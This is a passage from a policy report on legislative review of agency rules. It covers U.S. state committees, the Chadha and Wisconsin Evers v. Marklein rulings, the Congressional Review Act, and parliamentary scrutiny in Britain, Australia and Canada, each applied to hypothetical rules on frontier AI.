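But a finding of deficiency does not by itself stop the rule. The committee sends the finding to the governor, who chooses whether to withdraw the rule, amend it or let it take effect, according to the statute in Justia's *Notification of finding of deficiency*. The governor usually appointed the head of the agency that wrote the rule, so a finding may do little when the legislature and the governor disagree.

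Kentucky's legislators can block a rule by passing a statute. The table of contents of the Kentucky Legislature's *Kentucky Revised Statutes*, updated in January 2026, lists 13 sections that make particular rules or proposed amendments unenforceable from dates between September 2021 and March 2025. They include rules on face coverings in schools, quarantine leave for school employees and telehealth in social work. Another section makes certain rules unenforceable if they took effect after a committee found them deficient. A committee's finding can therefore help the full legislature identify rules to block, even when the governor ignores the finding.

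### New York, Connecticut and West Virginia

New York's Administrative Regulations Review Commission, a joint body of senators and assembly members, examines proposed rules. It can hold hearings and send comments to an agency, but it cannot stop a rule. If the new office in the Department of Financial Services adopted rules under the RAISE Act, the commission could object that a reporting duty went beyond the statute or cost too much. If the office disagreed, opponents would have to persuade the legislature to pass a bill or a court to set the rule aside.

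In Connecticut, an agency must submit a proposed regulation to the Legislative Regulation Review Committee, which can approve it, disapprove it or send it back for correction. If the committee doesn't act within 65 days, the regulation counts as approved under the state's Uniform Administrative Procedure Act.

In West Virginia, the Legislative Rule-Making Review Committee studies a proposed rule and recommends what the legislature should do. Most major rules then need an authorizing bill. If the legislature does not pass one before the session ends, the agency cannot put the rule into effect. The regular session lasts only 60 days and comes early in the year, so a rule that misses one session is generally delayed until the next.

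### Why the default matters more than the label

Terms such as "committee approval" can mislead readers about what happens when legislators do not act. Connecticut requires committee approval, but a regulation there can take effect without anyone voting for it. West Virginia's committee formally only makes a recommendation, but a rule fails if the legislature does not act on the bill to authorize it.

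If a rule takes effect unless a committee acts, its opponents must get it onto an agenda, gather a quorum and find a majority. In Kentucky, for example, a rule takes effect if a committee fails to meet or to put the rule on its agenda within the review period, according to FindLaw's *Adoption and effective date of ordinary administrative regulation*. A chair there can't block a rule by refusing to hold a meeting.

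When a rule fails unless the legislature approves it, the agency and its supporters, rather than the rule's opponents, have to get it on the calendar and win votes in each chamber before the session ends. A few members can defeat the rule without explaining themselves or casting a recorded vote, which makes it hard to tell whether legislators rejected it on its merits, responded to lobbying or ran out of time.

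In Illinois, a rule takes effect unless the committee acts. If eight members vote to prohibit it, the rule stays blocked unless the 177-member General Assembly overrules them within 180 days. This can be harder if the committee blocks a rule in June, because the General Assembly normally finishes its main session by the end of May and the 180 days would include a long summer recess.

Illinois turned its committee's power to delay rules into a veto by changing what happens when a 180-day prohibition ends. The Joint Committee on Administrative Rules' published rules, *Joint Committee Action*, still contain text from 1994 that describes the earlier version. The committee needed the same three-fifths vote to block a rule for 180 days, but the rule then took effect unless both chambers had voted to keep it out. Under the current statute, the rule stays blocked by default. Wisconsin's committee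 had a comparable veto until it lost in court in 2025.

Which default is better for safety depends, as with delay, on whether the rule adds to developers' duties or relaxes them.

### Emergency rules

These notice periods are too long for an emergency, so states let agencies act first and face review later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Emergency rulemaking* defines an emergency as any situation that an agency reasonably finds to be a threat to the public interest, safety or welfare. Once the agency gives its reasons in writing, it can adopt a rule without prior notice or a hearing, and the rule can take effect as soon as the agency files it.

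An emergency rule lasts at most 150 days, and an agency normally can't adopt the same one again within 24 months, so it has to start on a permanent rule almost immediately. The ordinary process takes at least 90 days if the committee uses its full 45 days, or 135 days with one extension. A second extension, allowed since July 2026, raises the minimum to 180 days. The emergency rule would then expire a month before a permanent one could replace it, which gives the agency a strong reason to refuse the second extension.

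The joint committee can review an emergency rule after it has taken effect. Three-fifths of the appointed members can suspend the rule if they find it objectionable and a serious threat to the public, according to the section reproduced in FindLaw's *Other Joint Committee action with respect to emergency or peremptory rulemaking*. The rule may have been in force for weeks by the time they vote. Developers would already have had to comply, and they could not undo some steps, such as handing over information.

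In August 2025, for example, the Illinois Department of Corrections adopted an emergency rule that let it scan prisoners' letters and deliver them digitally, which it said would keep drugs out of prisons. The joint committee objected in September but left the rule in force, and told the department to listen to prisoners, families and lawyers before trying to make it permanent. The department then added exceptions for some photographs and used books, clarified the treatment of legal mail and offered free printed copies. In January 2026, as the emergency rule neared its 150-day limit, the committee allowed a permanent version, according to NPR Illinois' *Oversight panel OKs rule on digitized prison mail in Illinois* (2026).

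The objection led to some concessions and a fuller public process, although advocates for prisoners said the final rule had not changed in substance. It did not lead to better evidence that scanning worked. The department had written "None" where it had to list the studies and data behind its proposal. The committee still let the rule proceed, citing the department's changes and public consultation.

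Members objected most to the use of emergency rules. Ryan Spain, the committee's Republican co-chair, said agencies had to stop using them on "these types of occasions" and follow the process for permanent rules, as Shaw Local's *Eye On Illinois* (2026) reports. His Democratic counterpart, Bill Cunningham, said legislators might settle the policy themselves.

The General Assembly can also remove the committee from the process. For the state budgets of fiscal years 1999 to 2006, it declared certain rules emergencies in advance and exempted them from the committee's power to prohibit or suspend them. A future AI statute could do the same, for example, for rules issued within 30 days of a major incident. The legislature could still overturn such rules by statute, but a small group of members could not delay them.

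### How agencies change rules to avoid an objection

Much of a committee's influence comes before it votes. An agency that has spent a year on a rule may change the text to suit the members rather than risk a fight. This bargaining is routine in Illinois, where the committee's rules refer to "agreements" between agency officials and committee staff on changes to a proposal. Members consider these agreements when they vote. If they are satisfied, they certify that they have no objection to the rule, which by then may differ a good deal from the agency's original proposal.

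Some of these changes will improve a rule. Staff who read hundreds of proposals are good at spotting a vague definition or a requirement without statutory authority. The same process can weaken a rule for reasons unrelated to law or safety. In the auditor qualifications example, staff might warn the agency that several members have heard complaints from developers. To avoid a prohibition, the agency could cut the experience requirement from two years to six months, or accept general software security experience instead of work on frontier models, and the rule would then pass with no objection on record.

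The public may have little chance to comment on changes an agency makes to satisfy the committee, even though the original proposal received public comment. Once the second notice period begins, the agency can make substantive changes only in response to the committee's objections or suggestions, and the proposal cannot go back to the first notice stage. An agency that modifies a rule to meet an objection doesn't have to hold another public hearing.

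Agencies also revise rules before they publish them. The Illinois Department of Human Rights discussed a draft of its AI employment rule with interested groups before formally proposing the rule in May 2026. Unlike the draft, the proposed rule let employers leave trade secrets out of their notices to workers and required them to notify unions. The changes favored both employers and workers, and they could have come from the consultation, the department's own reconsideration or concern about the committee.

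Such changes make it hard to measure a committee's influence from its formal votes. The Kentucky Resources Council, an environmental advocacy group, opposed a bill to strengthen legislative review in its state, arguing that the existing process worked well enough. As evidence, its *testimony hb 40* reports that from 2005 to 2023, fewer than 0.3% of the rules the subcommittee reviewed took effect despite a finding of deficiency. The figure shows that governors seldom overrode the committees, but it leaves out rules that agencies withdrew or amended, including any they had weakened to avoid a finding.

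## What courts allow, and how Congress cancels rules instead

Nearly every American constitution sets a fixed procedure for changing what the law requires of people outside the legislature. Both chambers must pass a bill (bicameralism), which then goes to the president or governor for signature or veto (presentment). A committee that blocks a rule makes such a change without either step. The U.S. Supreme Court ended committee vetoes in Congress on this ground in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), and the Wisconsin Supreme Court did the same in that state in *Tony Evers v. Howard Marklein* (2025). Congress now cancels rules by passing a disapproval resolution, which the president can veto.

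### INS v. Chadha

The federal case concerned the deportation of Jagdish Rai Chadha, who came from Kenya, held a British passport and had overstayed a student visa that expired in 1972. In June 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation, finding that he had lived in the United States for more than seven years, had a good character and would suffer extreme hardship if he had to leave. The immigration statute required a report to Congress on each suspension, and either chamber alone could cancel a suspension by resolution.

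The House used this power in December 1975, a few days before it would have run out. Representative Joshua Eilberg, who chaired the immigration subcommittee, introduced a resolution against Chadha and five others, out of 340 cases his committee had reviewed. Members had no printed copy, held no debate and took no recorded vote. They relied on Eilberg's statement that the six did not meet the legal requirements, particularly on hardship. A year earlier, a colleague had asked Eilberg whether a similar resolution confirmed what the attorney general intended to do. Eilberg largely agreed, although the resolution overruled the attorney general. Most members had no way to tell whether the attorney general's decisions were right.

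Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for six justices, reasoned that an action by Congress is legislative if it is meant to change, and does change, the legal rights or duties of people outside Congress. The House vote met this test because it required the attorney general to deport Chadha, who could otherwise have stayed. The Senate therefore had to agree to it, and the president had to have a chance to veto it. The Constitution lets one chamber act alone in a few cases, such as when the House impeaches or the Senate approves a treaty, but not to cancel an official's decision.

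Agencies also change people's rights when they make rules, and they don't pass bills either. Burger answered this objection in a footnote, writing that an agency acts under a statute that Congress and the president have already enacted, and that courts can stop it from going beyond that statute.

Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result for a narrower reason. He thought the House had acted as a court by deciding whether six named people met a legal standard, without giving them a hearing or a lawyer. His reasoning would have left open whether vetoes of general rules were constitutional. But it would count heavily against a committee veto of an emergency order or a verifier's license under the FRONTIER Act, since each of those decisions concerns a single company.

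Justice Byron White dissented. Congress had put legislative vetoes into nearly 200 statutes, and he thought that without them it faced a "Hobson's choice" between a hopeless attempt to write every detail itself and giving up control to unelected officials. Presidents since Herbert Hoover had accepted vetoes in exchange for broader powers. Under one such arrangement, they had sent Congress 115 plans to reorganize the government, and Congress had rejected 23. If an agency could make binding rules without Congress passing a bill, White saw no reason Congress could not keep a right to reject them.

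White's argument is strongest in fields like frontier AI, where legislators cannot predict which tests or thresholds will matter and so must delegate broadly. But it gives less support to committee vetoes. White acknowledged that the presidents who accepted vetoes by one or both chambers had regularly objected to vetoes by committees.

### From deportation to agency rules

White complained that the Court had condemned every legislative veto because of an unusual case about individuals. Less than two weeks later, in July 1983, the justices affirmed two appeals court decisions against vetoes of agency rules. One veto let either chamber block the federal energy regulator from extending a natural gas pricing scheme to more industrial users. The other let both chambers together reject a trade rule from the Federal Trade Commission.

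Justice White dissented again, describing both vetoes as compromises that had helped the laws pass. After arguing about gas prices for months, the House and Senate agreed to start with a small class of users, because the veto let them see the results before committing the country to a larger scheme. White added that the president has no veto over the rules of an independent agency such as the trade commission. Removing Congress's veto therefore left the agency without direct control by any elected official.

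The trade commission case shows that, under the ruling, even a vote by both chambers cannot cancel a federal rule if the president has no chance to veto the cancellation. A congressional committee therefore cannot have a binding veto over AI rules, even if using it requires a large majority or votes from both parties.

Congress can still require reports and put an end date on an agency's authority, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Chadha*. It can also delay when rules take effect. White mentioned a 1941 decision that approved a delay during which Congress could consider legislation, though he thought this a poor substitute because Congress still had to pass a new law to stop the agency. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day wait before a higher threshold takes effect is probably lawful too, because the statute sets the length of the wait and no committee decides when it ends.

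Congress could require an emergency order against a frontier model to expire after a set number of renewals unless Congress passed a law to continue the order. It could not give that decision to one committee or one chamber.

### The five powers in Wisconsin

*Chadha* interprets the federal Constitution, so state courts can read their own constitutions differently. Wisconsin's Supreme Court did so for 33 years. In 1992 it upheld a three-month suspension of a rule that let employers pay some migrant workers less than the minimum wage, because the suspension was temporary and only a law could make it permanent. In 2020 the court reasoned that if one three-month suspension was constitutional, two were as well.

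Meanwhile the Legislature kept expanding the powers of its Joint Committee for Review of Administrative Rules. When legislators created the committee in 1966, it had nine members, and six had to agree to suspend a rule. If the Legislature then failed to pass a bill repealing the rule, the committee could not suspend it again. Legislators gave the committee power over proposed rules in 1979, and in 2017 they allowed repeated suspensions and indefinite objections. By 2025 the committee had ten members and could act by a majority of those present, so as few as four people, or 3% of the Legislature, could stop a rule.

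Governor Tony Evers and several state agencies challenged five sections of the state's rulemaking law.

| Section | What the committee could do | How long the rule could be blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 227.19(5)(c) | Hold every proposed rule while it reviewed the text | 30 days, or 60 with an extension; longer if the Legislature was out of session |
| 227.19(5)(d) | Object to a proposed rule | Until a bill supporting the objection failed, which could take until the end of the session |
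| 227.19(5)(dm) | Object indefinitely to a proposed rule | Until the Legislature passed a bill authorizing the rule |
| 227.26(2)(d) | Suspend a rule already in force | Until a bill supporting the suspension failed |
| 227.26(2)(im) | Suspend the same rule again | No limit |

The committee could therefore choose what would happen if the Legislature did nothing. The rule could take effect after an ordinary objection but would end after an indefinite one.

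The main example in the case was a ban on conversion therapy, which attempts to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. A state licensing board had classed the therapy as unprofessional conduct for therapists and social workers. The committee objected in June 2020, and the ban could not take effect until December 2022, after a bill against it failed in the Legislature. Six weeks later the committee held a hearing, where two people asked for a suspension and 20 supported the ban. Members voted 6 to 4 to suspend it as arbitrary and contrary to what the Legislature intended. Representative Adam Neylon said at the hearing that members were not there "specifically to discuss the merits" of the therapy, according to PBS Wisconsin's *Evers, Republicans and the fight over state government power*. The ban returned in 2024 after another bill failed.

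The case also covered an updated commercial building code, which the committee had blocked indefinitely in September 2023.

### How the Wisconsin justices divided

The court ruled on July 8, 2025. Chief Justice Jill Karofsky wrote the majority opinion, which Justices Ann Walsh Bradley, Rebecca Dallet and Janet Protasiewicz joined. Justice Brian Hagedorn agreed in part and dissented in part. Justices Annette Ziegler and Rebecca Grassl Bradley each wrote a dissent.

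The justices voted 4 to 3 to strike down all five sections, but five of them agreed that the committee had acted unconstitutionally when it blocked the building code. Godar (2025), in *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2024-25 Term Review and 2025-26 Preview*, therefore calls the decision a mix of 4–3 and 5–2.

Karofsky adopted the test from *Chadha* and overruled the earlier Wisconsin decisions. An objection changed the duties of officials, because it stopped them from making rules that a statute required. A suspension changed the rights of the public. When the committee suspended the board's ban on conversion therapy, for example, therapists could offer it again. Each action therefore needed a bill, and none of the five sections required one before the committee acted.

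She also wrote that even the automatic 30-day pause was invalid, because the constitution makes no exception for temporary violations. The committee could end the pause early or extend it, which gave its members control over when an agency could act. This part of the ruling matters for any state considering a power to delay AI rules as a milder alternative to a committee veto.

Hagedorn argued that the majority contradicted itself by treating rulemaking as an executive power when the committee blocked a proposed rule and as a legislative power when the committee suspended a rule in force. He also pointed out that bicameralism and presentment describe how a bill becomes a statute, and that the majority never explained why they should govern rules made under a statute. He would have kept the 1992 precedent and decided only the building code dispute. The committee's objection failed even under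 that precedent, since it could last indefinitely without a vote of the full Legislature. The conversion therapy ban was already back in force, so he saw nothing left to decide about it.

Ziegler objected that the majority had borrowed a federal test without analyzing the text of Wisconsin's constitution. She argued that all three branches had accepted the committee's role for decades, and that the Legislature had delegated power on the understanding that it could review the resulting rules. Every administrative rule would be unconstitutional, she said, if agencies had to meet the same test. She accused the majority of favoring an executive branch under Democratic control over a Republican legislature.

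Grassl Bradley accepted the conclusion Ziegler offered as a warning. In her view, the people of Wisconsin gave lawmaking power only to their elected representatives, who cannot pass it on to officials. If courts allow that transfer anyway, she saw no principle that would let them enforce the delegation but strike out its conditions.

The dissenters' charge of a double standard is hard to answer completely. The best reply, from Burger's footnote, is that an agency acts under a statute that both chambers and the governor approved, and that a court can enforce the statute's limits. But Wisconsin's committee also acted under a statute, which allowed it to object to or suspend rules on only seven grounds. *Wisconsin Supreme Court Decision Limits Legislative Oversight of Administrative Rulemaking*, an analysis by the law firm Boardman Clark, notes that the ruling leaves open where agencies get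 their power to make law and expects later cases to raise the question again.

### What the ruling left in place

Wisconsin Attorney General Josh Kaul welcomed the decision the day it came out. He said a small group of legislators could no longer block "common-sense administrative rules indefinitely" (Wisconsin Department of Justice, *AG Kaul Comments on Wisconsin Supreme Court Decision*, 2025).

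The Legislature can still change an agency's authority by statute or challenge a rule in court, as Grosz explained in a July 2025 analysis for the Wisconsin Legislative Council. It is less clear whether agencies must still wait for the standing committees, which have up to 60 days to examine a proposal before it reaches the joint committee. The court did not rule on that stage, but its reasoning about a 30-day pause could apply to a 60-day one. Grosz advised that an agency could avoid doubt by waiting anyway. If it did not wait, an opponent could ask a court to invalidate the rule for improper procedure.

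The same court has also limited the Legislature's finance committee. In 2024 it ruled 6 to 1 that the committee could not block the Department of Natural Resources from spending money the Legislature had already approved. In 2025 it held unanimously that the committee could not require its own approval before the state settled certain lawsuits. The justices agree more readily when a committee takes over spending or litigation, which look like executive work, than when it reviews rules. A reversal is unlikely soon. Godar expected liberal-leaning justices to keep their majority whatever the result of the April 2026 court election.

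### Other states' courts and constitutions

The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that courts in at least three other states had already rejected this kind of review. West Virginia's high court ruled in 1981 that a few committee members could not approve or reject properly made rules. West Virginia's current procedure avoids the problem because it ends with a bill. New Jersey's high court struck down a legislative veto in 1982. Missouri's high court followed *Chadha* in 1997 and held that even a 20-day pause for committee review was unconstitutional.

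Idaho's Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in *Mead v. Arnell* (1990), adopting the reasoning of White's dissent. In 2016, Idaho voters added the power to Article III of the state constitution, which lets the legislature reject a rule by a vote of both chambers, without the governor's signature.

New Jersey voters effectively reversed their court's decision with a constitutional amendment in 1992. Under the amendment, if the legislature finds that a rule conflicts with the intent of the statute that authorized it, it sends that finding to the governor and the agency. The agency then has 30 days to amend or withdraw the rule. If it refuses, a majority of all the members of each chamber can invalidate the rule.

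Connecticut's constitution goes further and allows disapproval by the General Assembly "or a committee thereof", so a committee there can block a regulation without the constitutional problem that defeated Wisconsin's committee veto. The Idaho and New Jersey provisions give the power to both chambers, so they would not by themselves authorize a veto by a small committee on AI.

The Illinois committee is more exposed to a legal challenge because its prohibition has much the same effect as Wisconsin's indefinite objection. If the committee blocked a rule on AI auditors, an agency or a safety group could ask Illinois courts to follow the Wisconsin decision, though it does not bind them.

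### The Congressional Review Act, step by step

Congress passed the Congressional Review Act in 1996. It satisfies *Chadha* because it cancels a rule by means of a new law.

An agency must submit each new rule to both chambers of Congress and to the Government Accountability Office (Crews 2026, *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*). A major rule, such as one with a yearly effect on the economy of $100 million or more, normally cannot take effect for at least 60 days. This gives Congress time to review the most expensive rules before companies have to comply with them.

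Members have 60 days to introduce a joint resolution disapproving the rule, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Congressional Review Act*. Because long congressional breaks don't count, the period can last several months. The resolution covers the whole rule, so Congress, unlike the Illinois committee, cannot remove one requirement and keep the rest.

Most bills in the Senate need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, but a disapproval resolution needs only a simple majority. This "fast track" also weakens the committees, because if a Senate committee has not acted on the resolution after 20 days, 30 senators can bring it to the floor by petition. Once both chambers pass the resolution, it goes to the president, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

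If the president signs, the rule loses all effect. The agency may not issue another rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress specifically authorizes it in a later law. The Act also prevents courts from reviewing what Congress does under it, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*. Congress can cancel a technical rule without giving any evidence, even though the agency that adopts it has to defend its evidence before a judge.

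The Congressional Review Act applies only to rules. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* notes that Congress cannot use it against orders in individual cases. It would therefore not cover the approval of a particular verifier or an emergency order restricting one frontier model.

But "rule" can cover more than formal regulations. In 2025 Congress canceled several federal land plans after the Government Accountability Office determined that they were rules under the Act. The government had adopted one, a plan for a petroleum reserve in Alaska, in April 2022, according to The Regulatory Review's *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025* (2026). If the FRONTIER Act passed, Congress might therefore be able to cancel the Secretary of Commerce's methods for judging imminent risk, even if the Secretary never adopted them as regulations.

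### Why cancellations follow a change of president

Congress had used the Congressional Review Act to cancel 42 rules by December 11, 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*. It canceled one in 2001, 16 in 2017, three in 2021 and 22 in 2025. President Trump signed 38 of the 42 resolutions. Agencies issued more than 109,000 rules between 1996 and March 2025 (Ballotpedia, *Congressional Review Act*), so the chance that Congress will cancel any particular rule is tiny. Even so, Republicans in Congress were still looking for new ways to use the Act in early 2026, according to *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* (Brugger, 2026).

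Each of those four years was the first of a new presidency, and a new president has no loyalty to the previous administration's rules. But presidents rarely agree to cancel rules that their own officials wrote, and opponents rarely have the votes to override a veto. President Biden vetoed 11 disapproval resolutions in 2023 and 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Uses of the Congressional Review Act under the Trump administration*.

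The Act also gives a new Congress a fresh period to disapprove rules that agencies issued in the last 60 legislative days of the previous Congress. In 2025, this "lookback" allowed Congress to disapprove Biden administration rules issued on or after August 16, 2024, according to the American Action Forum. Agencies therefore try to finish important rules well before a presidential election.

The Congressional Review Act will probably do little about frontier AI rules before 2029, because until then Trump could veto any resolution against his own Commerce Department's rules. If the FRONTIER Act became law in the spring of 2027, the first rules would be due that autumn, long before the next lookback period. Later revisions of those rules would be more vulnerable.

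### Canceling a FRONTIER Act rule

Suppose the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security issues revised minimum requirements for frameworks in October 2028. Under them, developers must test whether every frontier model can help with biological weapons before employees use it internally. Companies complain about the cost. Early in 2029, a new Congress passes a disapproval resolution, and a new president signs it.

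The resolution would cancel the whole revision, including any parts nobody opposed. The previous requirements would apply again, as if the revision had never taken effect. If Congress had instead canceled the first set of requirements, developers would have only the statute's general list of topics to follow.

The resolution would not repeal the FRONTIER Act, so the Under Secretary would still have to keep minimum requirements in place. In 2025, Congress likewise canceled the Environmental Protection Agency's rule for a charge on waste methane emissions without repealing the Inflation Reduction Act, which created the program. If a canceled rule was needed to meet a statutory deadline, the Congressional Review Act gives the agency a year from the date of the resolution to meet it.

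Replacing the canceled rule would be difficult because the Congressional Review Act bars a new rule that is "substantially the same" but does not define the phrase. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program treats the courts' role in interpreting the Act as an open question. The FRONTIER Act lists the topics that frameworks must cover, so any new requirements would overlap considerably with the canceled ones. A cautious official might limit the biological tests to models that companies plan to release, or omit the tests. The FRONTIER Act's existing instruction to make rules would not help, because only a law passed after the resolution can lift the bar.

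This restriction has no end date. If Congress canceled a rule on internal use of untested models because the evidence of danger was weak, and researchers showed in 2031 that such use was dangerous, the Under Secretary would still have to write a rule different enough to survive a challenge or ask Congress for permission.

The bar could also keep developers under the law. If Congress canceled an increase in the computing threshold, the Under Secretary could not adopt substantially the same increase without a new law, even if ordinary models had passed 10^26 operations by then.

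## How parliaments in Britain, Australia and Canada scrutinise rules

In Britain, Australia and Canada, a statute can let legislators cancel a rule without passing a bill, so the constitutional problem that ended committee vetoes in Congress and Wisconsin hardly arises. The obstacle is political, because ministers hold office with the support of a majority in the elected chamber. That chamber normally rejects a minister's rule only if members of the minister's own side rebel. Legislators have therefore come to rely on committees that check whether rules are lawful and clear and, in Britain and Australia, on upper chambers that governments seldom control.

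### British procedures and their defaults

Most delegated rules in Britain are statutory instruments. The statute that authorises each instrument sets out how Parliament will examine it, and some statutes provide for no examination, according to UK Parliament's *The Legislative Process*. The Hansard Society's *In the rush to prepare for Brexit parliamentary scrutiny will suffer* reports that about three-quarters of the instruments that go before Parliament in a normal session follow the negative procedure. A negative instrument is law unless the House of Commons or the House of Lords votes to annul it, usually within 40 days. The 40 days exclude any period when both Houses are away for more than four days.

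A member of Parliament who objects can submit a motion called a "prayer". According to UK Parliament's *Negative procedure*, a prayer from the official Opposition is likely to be debated, though this is not guaranteed, while one from an ordinary member probably won't be. A debate can also come too late to annul an instrument. The Hansard Society's *End of session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process* describes three debates that the Commons scheduled after the 40 days had run out, when members could only vote that the government should revoke the instruments.

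The affirmative procedure requires both Houses to approve an instrument, which normally takes six to eight weeks, according to the Hansard Society's *Changing EU 'exit day'*. Urgent instruments can take effect before Parliament approves them, but lapse if it doesn't do so in time.

A few statutes use a strengthened affirmative procedure, also called super-affirmative. Under the Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006, for example, a minister can publish a draft order and must then consider any comments that committees and the public make in the next 60 days. The minister can revise the draft before asking both Houses to approve it. A committee can recommend that the order not proceed, which stops it unless the whole House overrules the committee. This power is the nearest British equivalent to a committee veto, but it covers only a small class of orders.

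| Procedure | What Parliament can do | What happens if Parliament does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Either House can annul the instrument, usually within 40 days | It stays in force |
| Affirmative | Both Houses vote on a draft | It never takes effect |
| Urgent ("made affirmative") | Both Houses vote after it takes effect, usually within 28 or 40 days | It lapses |
| Strengthened affirmative | Committees comment on a draft, then both Houses vote on the final version | It never takes effect |

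Parliament generally cannot amend an instrument under any of these procedures. *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments*, a chapter from an official report on reforming the House of Lords, observes that members are naturally reluctant to reject a whole instrument when most of it causes no concern. If a British rule set sensible qualifications for AI auditors but raised the computing threshold too far, members would have to accept or reject both, whereas the Illinois committee could strike out only the threshold.

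### How often Parliament has rejected a rule

The Commons has annulled six negative instruments since 1946, according to the Hansard Society: four in 1951, one in 1953 and one in 1979. It last refused to approve an affirmative instrument in July 1978, according to UK Parliament.

The Lords has rejected slightly more instruments. Peers rejected an order imposing sanctions on Southern Rhodesia in 1968 and an order on election expenses in London in 2000. They also annulled a set of London election rules on February 22, 2000. According to Hansard (2002), the official record of Parliament, this was the only outright rejection of a negative instrument that the House could find in its records. Peers refused to approve an order on casino licenses in 2007 and one on legal aid in 2012.

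Hodder Education Magazines' *The dangers of delegated legislation* cites a 2016 lecture by Lord Judge, a former head of the English judiciary, who counted 17 rejections among 170,000 instruments since 1950, or one in 10,000. The article counts six rejections by the Lords since 1968, but one of these is a 2015 vote on tax credits in which peers only postponed their decision. The government responded to that vote by threatening to reduce the Lords' powers.

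That reaction helps explain why peers hold back from rejecting statutory instruments, since an unelected chamber that often used this power would probably lose it. Peers can delay most bills for about a year at most, but the Commons cannot override them on a statutory instrument. As w4mp's *Legislation* explains, an affirmative instrument fails if the Lords rejects it, even if the Commons has approved it.

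The figures leave out instruments that ministers withdrew or rewrote to avoid a defeat, so they understate Parliament's influence. They are also weak evidence of how carefully members read the rules they approved. The Hansard Society's *Living on a prayer (motion)* found that, in the debates it examined, the Commons spent a median of 70 minutes on negative instruments and 20 minutes on affirmative ones. Thirty-seven of the affirmative debates lasted 10 minutes or less. Negative instruments are debated mainly because someone objects to them, whereas affirmative ones need a vote whether or not anyone is interested. Requiring Parliament to approve a rule therefore doesn't ensure that members give it much attention.

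### Legality, policy and the parent bill

In Britain, different committees examine different questions about a rule. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, with members from both Houses, checks legality and drafting. It can report that a minister has exceeded the parent statute or used a power in an unexpected way, but it cannot consider whether the policy is wise. Its report does not directly affect an instrument's progress through the Commons, according to the Study of Parliament Group's *Evidence on delegated legislation* (1996). The Lords normally waits for the report before voting on an affirmative instrument.

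The Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee examines the policy behind instruments. It draws them to the "special attention" of the House if, for example, they are politically important, may not achieve their aim or come with a poor explanation. In October 2025 it examined a Home Office instrument that canceled rules on reporting child sexual abuse material because the online portal for the reports was not ready. According to a member speaking in Hansard's *Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2025), the committee thought the department's explanatory memorandum was inadequate, and the Home Office agreed without a vote to write a better one.

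The third committee, the Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, acts before any rule exists. It reads bills and advises whether they give ministers too much power or provide too little scrutiny of its use. Its *7th Report* (2026) covered nine bills, including one on the cybersecurity of essential networks. If a British AI bill let a minister set the computing threshold by regulation, the committee could recommend that Parliament fix the threshold in the statute or require the affirmative procedure for changes. Members do not need to know the right threshold to judge this well.

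### Australia: a deadline that works against the government

Australia's Legislation Act 2003 lets either house of the federal Parliament disallow most delegated rules. The government must present a rule to each house within six sitting days of registering it. Members of each house then have 15 sitting days to give notice of a motion to disallow all or part of the rule. Parliament sits for only part of the year, so 15 sitting days can span several months.

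If the house has not dealt with the motion within another 15 sitting days, the law treats the rule as disallowed. A British government can usually defeat a prayer by leaving no time for it, but an Australian government that tried this would lose its rule. It also could not make substantially the same rule for six months without that house's permission. A regulator could still try again sooner than under the Congressional Review Act, whose bar on similar rules has no end date.

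Australia's Senate makes the most use of the power to disallow rules, because its electoral system seldom gives the government a majority there. Its Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Delegated Legislation checks rules against a list of principles, such as whether the parent statute authorizes them, whether the agency consulted the people affected and whether the subject is important enough to need a full act. The committee doesn't judge the merits of a policy, but it can alert senators to a rule that raises significant issues.

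If the committee finds a problem, it usually writes to the minister. If the answer is still unsatisfactory as the 15 days run out, the chair gives a "protective" notice of motion to disallow the rule. This preserves the Senate's right to vote while the discussion continues, and gives the minister a deadline. If the minister promises to amend the rule, improve its explanatory statement or ask Parliament to change the parent statute, the committee withdraws its notice and keeps track of the promise.

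This arrangement gives a small committee considerable influence but no veto, since only the whole Senate can vote the rule down. The threat of disallowance is credible partly because the committee limits itself to questions on which government and opposition senators can agree. Individual senators can also seek disallowance because they dislike a policy, and the outcome then depends on party numbers. In November 2014 the Senate disallowed regulations that had loosened consumer protections in financial advice, after two senators from outside the main parties stopped supporting them.

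An Australian-style committee could help improve AI rules. If a regulator required developers to submit "adequate" safety tests without saying what counted as adequate, the committee could object to the vagueness and get the regulator to promise a definition. But its usual remit would give it no grounds to object to weak tests that were clearly defined.

### Canada: a strong power for legal defects

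Canada's Standing Joint Committee for the Scrutiny of Regulations reviews rules after departments and agencies have made them. It has members from both chambers, and one of its two chairs comes from the official Opposition. Like its British and Australian counterparts, it looks at legality and drafting, including whether a rule conflicts with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

The committee can start disallowance itself. Under the Statutory Instruments Act, it first gives the authority that made the regulation at least 30 days' warning. It can then send both chambers a report with a resolution to revoke all or part of the regulation. Each chamber is taken to agree after 15 sitting days unless a minister files a motion against the resolution, which forces a debate and a vote. If both chambers agree, the authority must revoke the text within 30 days or any longer period the resolution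 allows.

The committee therefore prevails if the government does nothing, but a government with a majority can still defeat it by asking for a vote. The Commons adopted a version of this procedure in 1986, and Parliament put it in statute in 2003. The committee has rarely used it. Most of its work consists of letters from its lawyers to departments, and it can take years of correspondence to get a single defect corrected. Such slow correction may be tolerable for a badly drafted fishing regulation, but it would be much less useful for a rule on frontier models.

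### How Ofcom's codes go before Parliament

Online safety is the closest British comparison for AI, because Parliament set broad duties for technology companies and left much of the detail to a regulator. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires social media and search companies to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes codes of practice that recommend specific measures. Companies can choose other measures, but under the Act a company that follows the code counts as having met the corresponding duty. Parliament has a text to review because Ofcom writes the codes, whereas the American state laws on frontier AI require each developer to write its own safety framework.

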